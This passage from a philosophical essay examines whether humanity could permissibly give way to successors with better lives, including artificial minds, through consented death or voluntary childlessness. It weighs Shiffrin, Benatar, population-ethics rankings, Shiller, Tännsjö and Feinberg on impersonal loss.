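One reply is that the successors will be glad to exist. Parfit tells of a man who wrote an angry letter to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit argues that if such a man had a right to a better start, he could waive it. The successors might do the same, though Parfit accepts that we cannot assume everyone would. They might also be glad to exist and still have a complaint, just as the man with the broken arm may be glad about the gold and still be entitled to complain about his arm. And if people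 design the successors, they can design them to be glad, which would make their gladness poor evidence that nobody wronged them.

I think the better reply is that the injured man already had a life, with an unbroken arm, and the rich man could have left him alone. Much of what is objectionable about dropping the gold seems to be that it intrudes on someone, whereas creation intrudes on nobody, because a being who does not exist has no life to disturb. Shiffrin could answer that the successors will bear their burdens whether or not they had a life before. That is true, and it means their creators need some justification, but it does not rule out a good life as that justification.

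High welfare alone doesn't answer Shiffrin's objection. If giving someone $5 million does not entitle the rich man to break their arm, neither does giving them $50 million. On her view, reducing the successors' burdens matters more than adding to their pleasures. A moderately happy being who never suffers much and can leave life painlessly would have less to complain about than an ecstatic one who sometimes suffers terribly.

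### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar is the best-known defender of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. His main argument, which he published in 1997 and developed in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), rests on four claims:

- The presence of pain is bad.
- The presence of pleasure is good.
- The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy its absence.
- The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless somebody exists who is deprived of it.

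Benatar compares existing with never existing. Someone who exists has pleasures, which are good, and pains, which are bad. If he had never existed, the absence of the pains would have been good, and the absence of the pleasures would not have been bad. Benatar concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, so coming into existence is always a harm.

He defends the two claims about absence by appealing to ordinary attitudes. People who have a miserable child can regret it for the child's sake, but people who decide not to have a happy child cannot regret it for that child's sake, since she never exists.

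The main reply is that these attitudes have a simpler explanation. The miserable child exists and suffers, which is reason enough to regret creating him. This explanation doesn't require the absence of pain to be good when it is good for nobody. Benatar answers that he is judging the absence by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. But by those interests, the absence of an excellent life seems bad, and it is hard to find a sense of "good" and "bad" in which the absence of pain is good but the absence of pleasure isn't bad.

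If Benatar is right, the successors' high welfare is no reason to create them. He accepts that a blissful life containing a single pinprick would be worse than never existing, so his argument would spare only successors who never experienced anything bad. Most people see this as a reason to doubt the asymmetry. Benatar also argues separately that even the best human lives are very bad. The successors could answer that argument if their lives really were better and they did not merely believe so.

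Neither Shiffrin nor Benatar gives a reason to prefer humans to successors. Human children do not consent to being born either, and their lives contain much more pain than a pinprick. Anyone who thinks these arguments forbid creating successors should think they also forbid having children, and should want the planet to end up without humans or successors.

### The humans who would never be born

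In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would create a man whose life would contain sixty years of suffering and no happiness. Clearly nobody should press it. But if the button would create a very happy man instead, most people think it would be fine not to press it.

Philosophers call this pattern the procreation asymmetry. It is the claim that people have a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create someone just because her life would be worth living. This claim is about what people have reason to do, whereas Benatar's asymmetry is about what is good or bad. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, reports that most secular people in the West accept the procreation asymmetry. He prefers a weaker version, on which there is some reason to create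 happy people, but less than there is to avoid creating equally unhappy ones.

If the usual version of the asymmetry is correct, nobody has to create children or successors for their own sake, and the humans who are never born have no complaint. This makes it easier to argue that replacement by childlessness is permissible, but harder to give a reason for choosing it. The convinced utilitarians in Dai's variant agree to give way because the successors' lives would be so good, which is not a reason to do so if the asymmetry is correct.

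It also makes the worst-off successors very important. Suppose that one in a million of ten billion successors has a life like Zeke's. Then 10,000 beings would be miserable, and high average welfare would not help them. If a life's being happy is no reason to create it, the happy lives cannot outweigh the miserable ones. The same would be true of future humans, many of whom would presumably have lives at least as bad. On McMahan's version, enough good lives could outweigh the bad ones, which seems to me a considerable advantage.

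In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) argues that preventing births wrongs nobody. She follows the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals' own reasons count as grounds for rejecting a principle, so it isn't enough that the world would be better without it. She considers four things that might make extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end civilisation and rational life, bring pain or death to existing people, and traumatise them. In her view, only the effects on existing people count.

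Her argument about births runs as follows:

1. To wrong someone is to fail to take her interests into account.
2. A principle that allows people not to create a child can burden that child only if she exists at some time.
3. If people follow the principle and do not create her, she never exists.
4. So the principle does not burden her, and she has no standpoint from which to reject it.

Finneron-Burns adds that existence is not itself an interest. It is what someone needs in order to have any interests.

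This view strongly favors replacement by childlessness. If everyone wants it, nobody dies early, and the society looks after its last members, the two considerations she allows barely apply. If people are instead replaced by consenting to die, whether they have a complaint depends on whether their consent is valid.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply that Finneron-Burns counts only people's interest in avoiding burdens and overlooks their interest in receiving benefits. They build on a posthumous paper, Parfit (2017), which holds that existing can be good for someone without being better for her than never existing. If people don't create her, they don't make her worse off, but they fail to do something that would have been good for her. Beard and Kaczmarek think this could give her a claim.

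Beard and Kaczmarek also point out that Finneron-Burns would presumably agree that creating a miserable person wrongs him, even though his only alternative, like a happy person's, was never to exist. So the fact that a benefit or burden comes from being created does not by itself make it morally irrelevant. Finneron-Burns can answer that the miserable person will exist to bear the burden, whereas the happy person, if never created, will not exist to miss the benefit. Beard and Kaczmarek would say that this assumes what she needs to prove. I don't think either side has an argument that the other must accept, and Beard and Kaczmarek themselves say that theirs could not force a contractualist to change her mind.

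Finneron-Burns also raises a practical worry about how much such claims would demand. A couple who stop at two children deny a third child an entire life, which seems to matter more than most reasons for stopping. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that claims to be created may weigh less than the claims of people who exist anyway. This is coherent, but claims to be created would have to weigh much less for ordinary family planning to remain acceptable.

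If possible people have claims, so do possible successors. Suppose the planet has room for either ten billion more humans, whose lives would each contain 60 units of good, or ten billion successors, whose lives would each contain 80. Each possible human misses out on 60 units if people choose the successors, and each possible successor misses out on 80 if they choose the humans. Discounting the claims of possible people doesn't change which claim is larger, because neither group exists yet and the discount applies equally to both. At a tenth of their full weight, the claims are 6 and 8.

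Beard and Kaczmarek were writing about extinction with no successors, and in that case their reply gives people a reason to continue humanity. It gives no such reason when the alternative is a population with better lives. Using it to defend continuing humanity in that case requires the further claim that people owe more to their own possible descendants than to other possible beings. Parents certainly owe more to the children they have, but it is much less clear that they owe more to children they will never have, since special duties of this kind seem to begin with an actual relationship.

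### A world that chooses to have no children

Vinding (2022) describes the clearest case of people ending humanity without wronging one another, "a world of voluntary non-procreation". Everyone there strongly prefers not to have children, and insentient robots look after them in old age. They know that humanity will end and think this is morally best. Vinding designed the case to exclude the frustrated preferences, violations of consent and violence that people usually have in mind when they call extinction terrible. Without these harms, he finds it unclear what would be bad about the outcome.

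Some people would say that it prevents trillions of happy lives. For them Vinding adds a button that would force the inhabitants to have children, with a vast and happy future population as the result. He stipulates that there is no other way to bring that population about. In a harsher version, the button also makes everyone alive suffer intensely for much of their lives. Consequentialists who think it very important to create happy lives then face a dilemma:

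- They can press the button, which means forcing an entire population to reproduce against its will.
- They can refuse, but then countless generations of happy people are apparently not important enough to override the preferences of one generation.

The second option is less damaging for non-consequentialists. Most of them think it wrong to take a kidney from an unwilling man to save two lives, without concluding that saving lives is unimportant. They can also say that happy future lives matter enormously but that nobody may force people to create them. Consequentialists can't easily say this, because they judge the forcing by its results, and some would press the button. The button case also concerns only whether anyone may interfere, not whether the inhabitants are choosing well.

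Vinding's people happen not to want children. Häyry sets out an argument that nobody should have them, whatever they want. He does not defend it as his own case for antinatalism. He wants to show how few premises someone would need to add to Parfit's work to reach that conclusion. Simplified, the steps are:

1. It is wrong to harm people without sufficient justification.
2. Causing someone to exist with a life not worth living harms him, even if he lives centuries later.
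3. Every family line eventually produces such a person.
4. Only the benefits to other people in the family line could justify the harm to him.
5. People should not sacrifice a few to benefit many in this way.
6. So nobody should have children.

But step 2 holds people responsible for lives very remote from anything they do. If someone saves a drowning girl who later has children, he becomes a necessary part of the cause of all her descendants' lives, including the worst. Hardly anyone would think this is a reason to let her drown. Häyry could say that the good it does her justifies the rescue, but he would then have to accept that a benefit to one person can justify a harm to another, and parents could make the same argument about their children.

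Even if the argument succeeds, it supports an empty world rather than a world of successors. Later generations would follow the first successors, and if any of their members had lives not worth living, creating the first successors would be wrong for the same reason. The argument would not apply if the world became so good that such lives no longer occurred, a possibility Häyry mentions but considers unrealistic. A defender of replacement would have to claim that the successors will make the world that good.

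Adding happy successors to Vinding's world also removes the problem for the consequentialist. If the successors can live only where humans do not, pressing the button would replace better lives with worse ones, so a total utilitarian would not press it. But one of Vinding's reasons for thinking that peaceful extinction might be the least bad outcome is that it prevents all future suffering, and that reason no longer holds if successors follow. Someone who cares mainly about suffering could therefore accept an empty world but object to filling it with successors.

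Vinding's case can also be reversed, so that a society wants to keep having children and the button would force its members to stop and make way for happier successors. A total utilitarian has the same kind of reason to press this button as to press Vinding's. Anyone who would not force Vinding's people to have children for the sake of future happiness should also not force this society to stop for that reason.

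## Whether the world with the successors is better

A society that agrees to be replaced presumably expects the world to be better afterward. "Better" could mean more total welfare, better lives on average, or a better outcome for particular people. Population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that ranks outcomes with different people in them, includes theories based on each of these meanings.

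A small example is enough to compare the three outcomes. Ten people have each had 40 units of lifetime welfare and can each have 40 more. If humanity continues, they live on and have ten children, who get 80 units each. With consented death, they die now and ten successors replace them, with 150 units each. With childlessness, they live out their lives and the same ten successors follow. To keep the sums simple, the example assumes that there are no later generations and that having no children lowers nobody's welfare.

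| | Humanity continues | Consented death | Childlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten people | 10 × 80 | 10 × 40 | 10 × 80 |
| Those who follow | 10 × 80 | 10 × 150 | 10 × 150 |
| Total | 1,600 | 1,900 | 2,300 |
| Average | 80 | 95 | 115 |

### Ranking the three options

Nebel's *Totalism without Repugnance* defines the total view as ranking outcomes by their sum of well-being. On this view, childlessness is best and continuing is worst. Consented death ranks above continuing because the ten people lose 400 units, but the successors have 700 more than the children would have had. The order is the same on the average view.

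The total view favours childlessness over death only because all the successors arrive either way. Suppose that waiting for the ten people to die naturally left room for only seven successors. Childlessness would then yield 1,850 units, and consented death would yield 50 more.

Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from the welfare of each life before adding the lives up, so a life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds that amount. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, explains that such views are attractive partly because they favour one long life over two short ones with the same combined welfare. St Jules suggested in richard_ngo's thread that this gives utilitarians a way to avoid replacement. Suppose ten people can either live out their lives with 80 units of welfare each and no successors, or die early with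 40 each and be replaced by ten beings with 45 each. Replacement raises total welfare from 800 to 850. But with a critical level of 10, replacement yields 650 and living on yields 700.

Subtracting a critical level from the value of each life counts against replacement only when replacement increases the number of lives. In the main example, twenty beings live whichever option people choose, because humans who aren't replaced have children. The subtraction therefore lowers the total value of every option by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same at any critical level.

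Prioritarians, who think a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is, also rank childlessness best, but they may rank consented death below continuing. Under consented death, the ten people have 40 units each instead of 80, while those who follow have 150 instead of 80. If each unit below 80 counts double, each loss of 40 counts as 80, which outweighs each gain of 70.

On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. We also assume that existing is never better for anyone than not existing. Childlessness is then better than consented death, because the same twenty beings live in both and the humans get 40 more units each under childlessness. But neither childlessness nor continuing is better than the other, because only the ten people live in both, and they do equally well in each.

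An argument that Mogensen takes from the philosopher John Broome suggests that a person-affecting view can't rank continuing above consented death. This is surprising, because the ten people lose half their welfare by dying and the successors would otherwise never have existed. Applied to this example, the argument adds a "meagre" outcome, in which the ten people live out their lives and ten successors get only 1 unit each.

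1. Continuing is not better than the meagre outcome, because it is better for nobody.
2. Consented death is better than the meagre outcome. The same twenty beings live in both, and each successor gains 149 units while each human loses 40.
3. If continuing were better than consented death, it would also be better than the meagre outcome.
4. So continuing is not better than consented death.

Broome calls the neutrality of added lives "greedy" because adding them can cancel out a loss to someone else. Mogensen mentions Johann Frick's proposal that the better of two outcomes can depend on what else people could have chosen. Someone who accepts this could deny step 3 and prefer continuing whenever continuing and consented death are the only options. Mogensen objects that the same outcomes could come about without anybody choosing them, and that it would be odd if their ranking then changed. So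 people who hold a person-affecting view have trouble maintaining that the early deaths of the living make things worse, though one might expect such a view to favor the living above all.

Negative utilitarians can't rank the options from these figures, because a life worth 80 units might contain 80 of happiness and no suffering, or 200 of happiness and 120 of suffering. They need to know how much suffering there is in each half of the ten people's lives, in the children's lives and in the successors' lives.

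Suppose every human suffers 20 units over a lifetime, half of it in each half of life. Continuing involves 400 units of suffering. If each successor suffers 10 units, consented death involves 200 and childlessness 300, so a negative utilitarian would rank both above continuing. If each successor suffers 60, consented death involves 700 and childlessness 800, so both rank below it. Consented death is always 100 units better than childlessness on this view, because early death spares the ten people their remaining suffering and their lost happiness doesn't count. But it would be better still if the ten died and nobody followed, which would leave only the 100 units they have already suffered.

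### Fewer successors with better lives

Now suppose the world can support only four successors, still with 150 units each.

| | Humanity continues | Consented death | Childlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,600 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Average | 80 | 71 | 100 |
| Total above a critical level of 50 | 600 | 300 | 700 |

The successors' lives are as good as before, but the total view now favours continuing humanity and the average view favours childlessness. A critical-level view favours childlessness if the critical level is above 33⅓, and otherwise favours continuing humanity. So it matters a great deal whether "higher welfare" for the successors means higher welfare for each being or a higher sum.

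Few people accept the average view when the numbers are more extreme. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, points out that almost everyone prefers a world of eight billion people to a world with one person whose life is slightly better than their average. Replacing humanity with a single successor would likewise make the world worse, even if the successor's life were far better than ours.

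The average of 100 also covers only the fourteen beings in the example. Including everyone who has ever lived can change which outcome has the higher average. Suppose a thousand earlier people averaged 20 units each. The average over all time is then about 21.18 if humanity continues and 21.10 with childlessness, so continuing is better. If they averaged 60, the figures are 60.39 and 60.55, so childlessness is better. Mogensen reports a general result by Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas that explains this. When the background population is large enough, the average view behaves like a critical-level view whose critical level is the background average. Most of the creatures that have ever lived on Earth were wild animals, and their average welfare may have been negative. If so, the average view would favour the more numerous humans. But it is hard to believe that whether people should make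 way for successors depends on the welfare of prehistoric animals.

The total view faces a difficulty known as the Repugnant Conclusion. In Nebel's example, it implies that ten billion flourishing humans would be worse than a large enough number of simple creatures, such as oysters, whose short lives contain only mild pleasures. People who reject this conclusion usually picture themselves as the flourishing humans. But if the successors' lives were as far above human lives as human lives are above oysters', anyone who thinks no number of oysters could outweigh the humans should also think no number of humans could outweigh the successors. Rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion therefore does not defend humanity if the successors are good enough.

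One way to avoid the conclusion is to measure welfare with two numbers instead of one. In the version Mogensen describes, one number measures higher goods, such as understanding or autonomy, and the other measures ordinary pleasures. The outcome with the greater sum of higher goods ranks higher, and pleasure only breaks ties. The figure of 150 is then not enough to rank the outcomes. If the successors have vast pleasure and no higher goods, a single human life with a little understanding outranks any number of them. If their higher goods exceed anything people have, a handful of successors might outrank ten billion humans.

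For some artificial successors, it isn't clear how many lives there are. Mogensen discusses a future that Robin Hanson has imagined, in which copies of scanned human brains do most of the work and many copies exist for only minutes or hours. Suppose the ten successors were instead 1,500 brief copies with 1 unit each. The total would be unchanged, but with a critical level of 50, the value of the childless option would fall from 1,300 to minus 73,200. These copies would hardly count as successors with better lives, though each might feel wonderful while it existed.

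### Animals

The example also leaves out every creature except the humans and their successors. Mogensen insists that all beings with moral status belong in the comparison, and there are many of them. The United States alone raised nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and it is unclear even whether their lives count as a gain or a loss. Knutsson cites two experts who rated their lives on a scale from minus 10 to 10. The agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave them 3, and the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields gave them minus 8.

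The comparison could change if the successors did not eat meat. With four successors, the total view favours continuing humanity by only 200 units, so it would favour childlessness if ending animal farming prevented more than 200 units of net suffering. In an interview that Qureshi and Wiblin published in 2026, Mogensen said that intensive farming would probably disappear under a civilisation of AI systems, since they would not need to eat. He was unsure whether wild animals would be better or worse off. Systems with values very unlike ours might well be indifferent to them.

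Mogensen also said in the interview that if concern for animals justifies any programme of human extinction, it would be a voluntary one. He based this on what each kind of extinction would destroy, not on consent. An asteroid that killed humanity would kill many wild animals too, and so, probably, would an AI takeover. He still thinks human extinction would be very bad, although these arguments make him less certain of it.

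### Where consent would have to come in

None of these rankings depends on the ten people's agreement, and Mogensen's formulas show why. Here *u* is an individual's lifetime welfare and *N* is the number of individuals who ever live.

- **Total:** add up *u* for everyone.
- **Critical-level:** add up *u* minus the critical level for everyone.
- **Average:** add up *u* and divide by *N*.
- **Variable value:** multiply the average by a quantity that grows with *N*, but ever more slowly. (Small populations then behave roughly as on the total view and large ones as on the average view.)
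- **Prioritarian:** add up a function of *u* that rises less steeply as *u* grows.

None of these views depends on whether anybody agreed, although a person-affecting view does require knowing who exists in each outcome, and a negative utilitarian needs a separate figure for suffering. Suppose the ten people refuse to be replaced and somebody kills them painlessly in their sleep. They have had 40 units each and the successors get 150 each, so the total is 1,900, the same as if they had agreed to die.

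Knutsson's objection to total utilitarianism still applies, because the theory makes it right to kill and replace everyone in Suboptimal Earth even if some other society would agree to be replaced. If anything, Dai's variant strengthens the objection. Most people find voluntary replacement far less repugnant than forced replacement, and if they are right, total utilitarians leave out something that matters.

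A utilitarian can reply that consent matters if welfare consists partly in getting what one wants. Killing people who want to live then frustrates one of their strongest preferences, while people who agree to die lose less. Suppose this frustration lowers the welfare of each of the ten people by 50 units. Forced replacement then yields only 1,400 units, which is worse than continuing.

But this reply only means that the successors' lives must be better still for forced replacement to be right. If they had 180 units each instead of 150, forced replacement would yield 1,700 and be right again. People can also consent to things they don't want. A convinced utilitarian may badly want to go on living but agree to die because he thinks he ought to. His preference is as frustrated as that of someone who refused, so on this reply his death is just as bad, despite his consent.

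Another view counts only those who exist already or will exist whatever people do. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009) reports that the utilitarian Peter Singer once tentatively suggested that this "prior existence" view might apply to self-conscious beings and the total view to other sentient beings. He later dropped the suggestion. On the prior existence view, continuing and childlessness are both worth 800 units and death is worth 400, so killing the ten people is clearly worse. But killing them is equally bad if they agree to it, because the view gives their consent no weight.

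The remaining reply is to add a separate constraint that nobody may kill a person without valid consent, whatever the effect on total welfare. This gives the answer most people want, but it gives up total utilitarianism as an account of right action and keeps only its ranking of outcomes. That position is respectable, and Mogensen deliberately leaves room for it. He assumes that how good an outcome is has some bearing on what people ought to do, but not that it is the only factor.

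Utilitarians have an argument against such constraints. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, from the same online textbook, denies that people can reasonably demand a veto over every trade-off that goes against their interests. It quotes Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who point out that anyone who supports taxing high earners to help the needy accepts that some people may bear burdens for others. This is a good argument against a veto over every trade-off, but a taxpayer gives up only some income, so someone can accept the tax and still insist on a veto over being killed.

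If the constraint is not absolute and a large enough gain can override it, then enough successors with good enough lives would again make it right to kill people who refuse. A theory also doesn't escape Knutsson's objection just by valuing things besides welfare. He points out that a theory that also valued beauty and courage could recommend destroying the world and replacing it with a happier and more beautiful one, if the killer acted courageously.

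Suffering-focused ethics has the same gap. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* argues, in reply to another of Mogensen's papers, that one may reasonably deny that extinction is bad, especially if it happens because people choose not to have children. That may be right, but in a theory that adds up suffering, their choice matters only if it changes the total, as it can by sparing people fear or grief. Any other reason it matters must come from outside the theory.

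### Shiller's argument for artificial successors

Shiller's argument that replacement would be good does not rely on total utilitarianism. It rests on what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, which says that we have moral reason to make comparatively small sacrifices for a much better future, even if the sacrifices change who will exist. He defends it by comparing it to the widely accepted principle that it is wrong to gain a little by doing far greater harm to future generations. It would be wrong, for instance, to keep warming the planet for profit, even if the people harmed would not otherwise have existed.

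Shiller thinks anyone who accepts the principle against harm should accept the principle of beneficence too. A choice that determines who will exist lowers no particular person's welfare. A duty not to lower the welfare of future generations must then be a duty not to choose a worse-off population over a better-off one, which is already a duty to choose the better-off one. He also argues that almost any policy with effects in the far future will do some harm there. If benefits had no weight against these harms, people would be barred from policies that were good on the whole.

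This argument is too quick, because someone could hold that people owe future generations a decent life but not the best life possible. That view would explain why it is wrong to leave them a ruined planet, without requiring anyone to replace human children, whose lives are already decent, with happier machines. Its drawback is that it gives people no strong reason to avoid large losses that still leave everyone above the decent level.

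To get from his principle to replacement, Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match human ones in every morally relevant way, without human failings such as cruelty and the decay of old age. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, so people would have to divide them between humans and artificial creatures. He thinks starting from scratch would probably be easier than improving humans, and that even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space. His conclusion covers only successors who have significantly better lives and use resources more efficiently, so it doesn't obviously apply when four successors take the place of ten children.

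Shiller admits that some people may doubt whether artificial minds are possible, or whether anyone could know that they had made one. If the ten successors in the example were not conscious and so had no welfare, childlessness would yield only 800 units, half of what continuing would yield. On the total view, people who go by expected welfare should choose childlessness over continuing only if they are at least 54% confident that the successors are conscious. For consented death they need to be more than 80% confident, because they also give up 400 units of their own welfare.

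Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humanity could go extinct through generational replacement or through each generation being much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He doesn't say anyone should be barred from having children, and he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to choose what kind of children to have. He claims only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do.

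His principle explains part of this restraint, since it applies only when existing people lose comparatively little, and dying early is a great loss. But whether a loss is comparatively small depends on the size of the gain. If ten deaths made room for a billion successors, the loss would be tiny by comparison. The limits on force and suicide therefore need a separate justification, much as a constraint does when a utilitarian adds it to the total view.

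It is also less clear than Shiller suggests that people would lose little by not having children. Suppose that each of the ten people loses 15 of their remaining 40 units of welfare by giving up children. The total with childlessness falls only to 2,150, so childlessness is still clearly better on the total view. But each person has lost more than a third of their remaining welfare. Whether that loss is comparatively small probably depends on how many successors benefit and for how long, and Shiller expects the benefits to continue through all later generations.

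### Tännsjö on stepping down

Tännsjö's newspaper article, in Knutsson's translation, reaches a similar conclusion from the way generations already succeed one another. He writes that it is good for individuals to die eventually, because new generations see the world with fresh eyes and enjoy life more than the old and tired. In his view, our successors would be a further step in the same direction, and would also be better at handling threats to their existence. He guesses that genetically improved beings would come first and artificial intelligences later. He imagines an eventual sky full of stars with "a blissful robot" behind each light, and invites his readers to rejoice with those who will take our place.

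The comparison with ordinary generations supports childlessness better than it supports early death. Parents normally live out their lives while their children grow up, and nobody thinks they should die at forty for their children's benefit. Knutsson notes that, as far as he knows, Tännsjö has never written favourably about killing everyone to replace them. But Tännsjö thinks a doctor ought to kill one healthy patient to save five others with her organs, if there are no bad side effects, and he attributes the contrary intuition to an evolved reluctance to kill with physical force. We therefore shouldn't infer that he objects in principle to killing everyone to replace them.

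The comparison also leaves out that people accept making way for the next generation partly because they raised it, taught it and often love it. Humans might feel something similar for successors they built and brought up, but however blissful the successors were, humans would not feel it for ones who merely arrived.

### If persons do not persist over time

Some people in Ngo's thread defended replacement by denying that anyone loses much by it. St Jules set out the premises on which someone could think so. The argument is for consequentialists who care about only one kind of value and don't mind in what order good and bad things happen. It then needs three more premises:

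1. Separate persons do not persist over time. Either each individual exists only briefly (empty individualism), or there is really just one individual who has everyone's experiences (open individualism).
2. Something can be good or bad only if it makes a difference to someone's experience.
3. It is better to create a better-off individual than a worse-off one or, if there is only one individual, better for that individual to have better experiences.

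If each individual exists only briefly, a woman who falls asleep will soon be gone whatever anyone does. The choice is between creating the somewhat similar woman who would wake up tomorrow and creating a happier successor. The successor is better under the third premise. The sleeper may have wanted the similar woman to wake up, but she will never experience the frustration of that wish, so it doesn't count under the second premise.

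St Jules did not think the ordinary belief in lasting persons has a very good basis, but the first premise still only weakly supports replacement. Even if people do not persist in any deep sense, they can still be connected to their future selves by memory, character and plans. Parfit, who argued that personal identity is not what matters, thought that these connections do matter. The woman who wakes up is connected in these ways to the woman who fell asleep, and the successor is not.

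John Halstead asked in Ngo's thread why it would be bad if someone vaporised you in your sleep and a perfect clone appeared a millisecond later. Perhaps it wouldn't be bad, but the clone would remember your life and carry on with it. At most, the case shows that people have no reason to mind being replaced by a duplicate, and the successors are not duplicates.

The second premise implies that a man whose friends secretly despise him is no worse off for it if he never finds out. St Jules defended the premise by arguing that otherwise the interests of people who died long ago could outweigh those of the living. This is a real problem, though one could avoid it by giving the interests of the dead less weight, or by counting only what people wanted for their own lives.

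Even if all the premises are true, the argument doesn't help someone who thinks consent is what makes replacement acceptable, because it also implies that killing the sleeping woman, who never agreed to anything, is an improvement. If nobody persists, agreement is also hard to make sense of, because the person who agrees to die next year is not the one who will die. St Jules added that all this holds only if everything else is equal, and that in practice one can't expect an attempt to replace people to go well.

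### Adding successors instead of replacing people

If there were a blissful robot behind every star, as Tännsjö imagines, humans could presumably still keep one of the stars. Shulman made this point in Ngo's thread, agreeing with a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. With billions of galaxies available, Shulman wrote, failing to leave existing beings one galaxy, or even one solar system, would be "ludicrously monomaniacal and overconfident".

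Suppose the available resources could support a billion successors with 150 units each, and ten human children with 80 units each take ten of the places. The loss is 700 units out of 150 billion, or about one part in 214 million. A strict total utilitarian would still have to say that the children should not exist, because the total is lower with them. So Shulman's point does not hold on a purely utilitarian view, which was Vinding's question. It is meant for people who are not completely confident in total utilitarianism. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that ending humanity would be a serious loss should be willing to accept a loss of one part in 214 million to avoid it.

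If there is room for everyone, even the total view favours adding the successors to humanity over replacing humanity with them. Ramiro observed that a utilitarian would rank the current population together with the successors above the successors alone. In the example, ten people, ten children and ten successors have 3,100 units between them, compared with 2,300 under childlessness. Other theories do not favour adding the children. The average falls from 115 to 103, because the children have less than the average of the others. On a person-affecting view, neither outcome is better, since the children gain nothing by existing, and a negative utilitarian counts only the children's extra suffering. But these are poor reasons to want humanity gone. The average view counts against the children because they would live beside happier beings, which does them no harm unless they mind the comparison.

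Shiller accepts something close to this when he says that a "token number" of humans could live on in small communities. He offers this as a concession to people who value diversity, and he thinks trivial numbers would be enough. Shulman's share is an equally trivial fraction of the whole, but it could still be large in absolute terms, since one galaxy out of billions could hold far more people than have ever lived.

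Dai's variant is harder, because its universe has no empty region left for the successors. But the humans could shrink their population over many generations, as Shiller suggests, and stop when they occupy a single galaxy instead of dying out. The successors would then have all the other galaxies, and the people who gave up those galaxies would still have descendants.

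## What could be lost if nobody is wronged

Suppose every adult has validly consented to be replaced, the youngest children have grown up and agreed, and the successors will be glad to exist, so that every individual's claim against replacement has been met. Someone could still think the world would suffer an impersonal loss, meaning a loss of value that is not a loss to any particular individual. Anyone who objects on this ground has to explain what would be lost and why successors with better lives would not make up for it.

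### Evils that are nobody's grievance

Feinberg recognizes such losses in *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), the last volume of the series that includes *Harm to Self*. He calls any state of affairs that people have reason to regret an "evil", and he distinguishes evils that give someone a grievance from those that don't. Some evils that give nobody a grievance still involve somebody's welfare. The boxer who agreed to the fight has lost two teeth, and the 14-year-old's son has had a bad start in life, though neither can complain that someone wronged him. Others, which Feinberg calls "free-floating", don't depend on anybody's welfare. His examples include the extinction of a species and the disappearance of a group's cultural identity.

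Dying sets back people's interests even when they consent to it, so it is bad partly because of its effect on their welfare. If childlessness is bad even when everyone is content with it, almost all of that badness must be free-floating, meaning that it doesn't depend on anyone's welfare.

Feinberg accepts that free-floating evils can be real, but he thinks they hardly ever justify a criminal prohibition, because a ban gives the people it restrains a grievance in order to prevent something that would have given nobody one. The case that troubles him most comes from the American writer Irving Kristol, who imagined adults freely agreeing to fight to the death in a stadium before a paying crowd. Feinberg thinks the best liberal reason for banning the fights is that spectators who learn to enjoy killing may go on to harm people who never agreed to anything. That reason doesn't apply to a society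 that gives way to its successors, because it leaves no brutalised public behind. So on Feinberg's view, a person can believe that the end of humanity would be a great evil and still have no right to prevent it by force.

### Whether extinction adds a loss of its own

Writers on human extinction disagree about whether it involves a free-floating evil. On one view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. The philosopher Jan Narveson held a view of this kind and concluded that people have no obligation to keep humanity going. Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion, on contractualist grounds, about whether anyone acts wrongly. On the opposing view, the permanent absence of human beings is a further loss, however gently it comes about. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but he thought that a universal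 refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

Sidgwick's reason for saying so does not count against voluntary replacement. He worried about happiness that nobody would ever feel, but the successors will feel more happiness than humans would have. Many accounts of the further loss do not count against replacement either. Mogensen observes that billions of people will die, many horribly, even if humanity does not go extinct, and that the key difference seems to be that others will survive them. In voluntary replacement, others also survive them. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill might not call it human extinction, since they use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. Someone who objects to replacement therefore has to identify a loss that remains even when others take humanity's place.

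The philosopher James Lenman doubts that the end of humanity matters impersonally even if nobody takes its place. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal standpoint it does not matter when humanity disappears. As Handfield, in *A good exit*, presents the argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. Humanity will end at some time, because the stars will eventually go out.
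2. Whenever it ends, the last generation will see its projects cut short.
3. Postponing the end passes this misfortune to a later generation but does not prevent it.
4. So, impersonally, there is no obvious reason to prefer a later end to an earlier one.

This is a good answer to someone who worries only about the last generation's disappointment, but not to someone who thinks more centuries of human life would be good in themselves. Every family eventually has to grieve for each of its members, but it still matters whether a man dies at thirty or at eighty. Lenman could reply that a longer life is better *for* the man, whereas humanity is not a subject for whom a longer history could be better. That reply is fair, but it leaves open whether a longer history could be better without being better for anyone.

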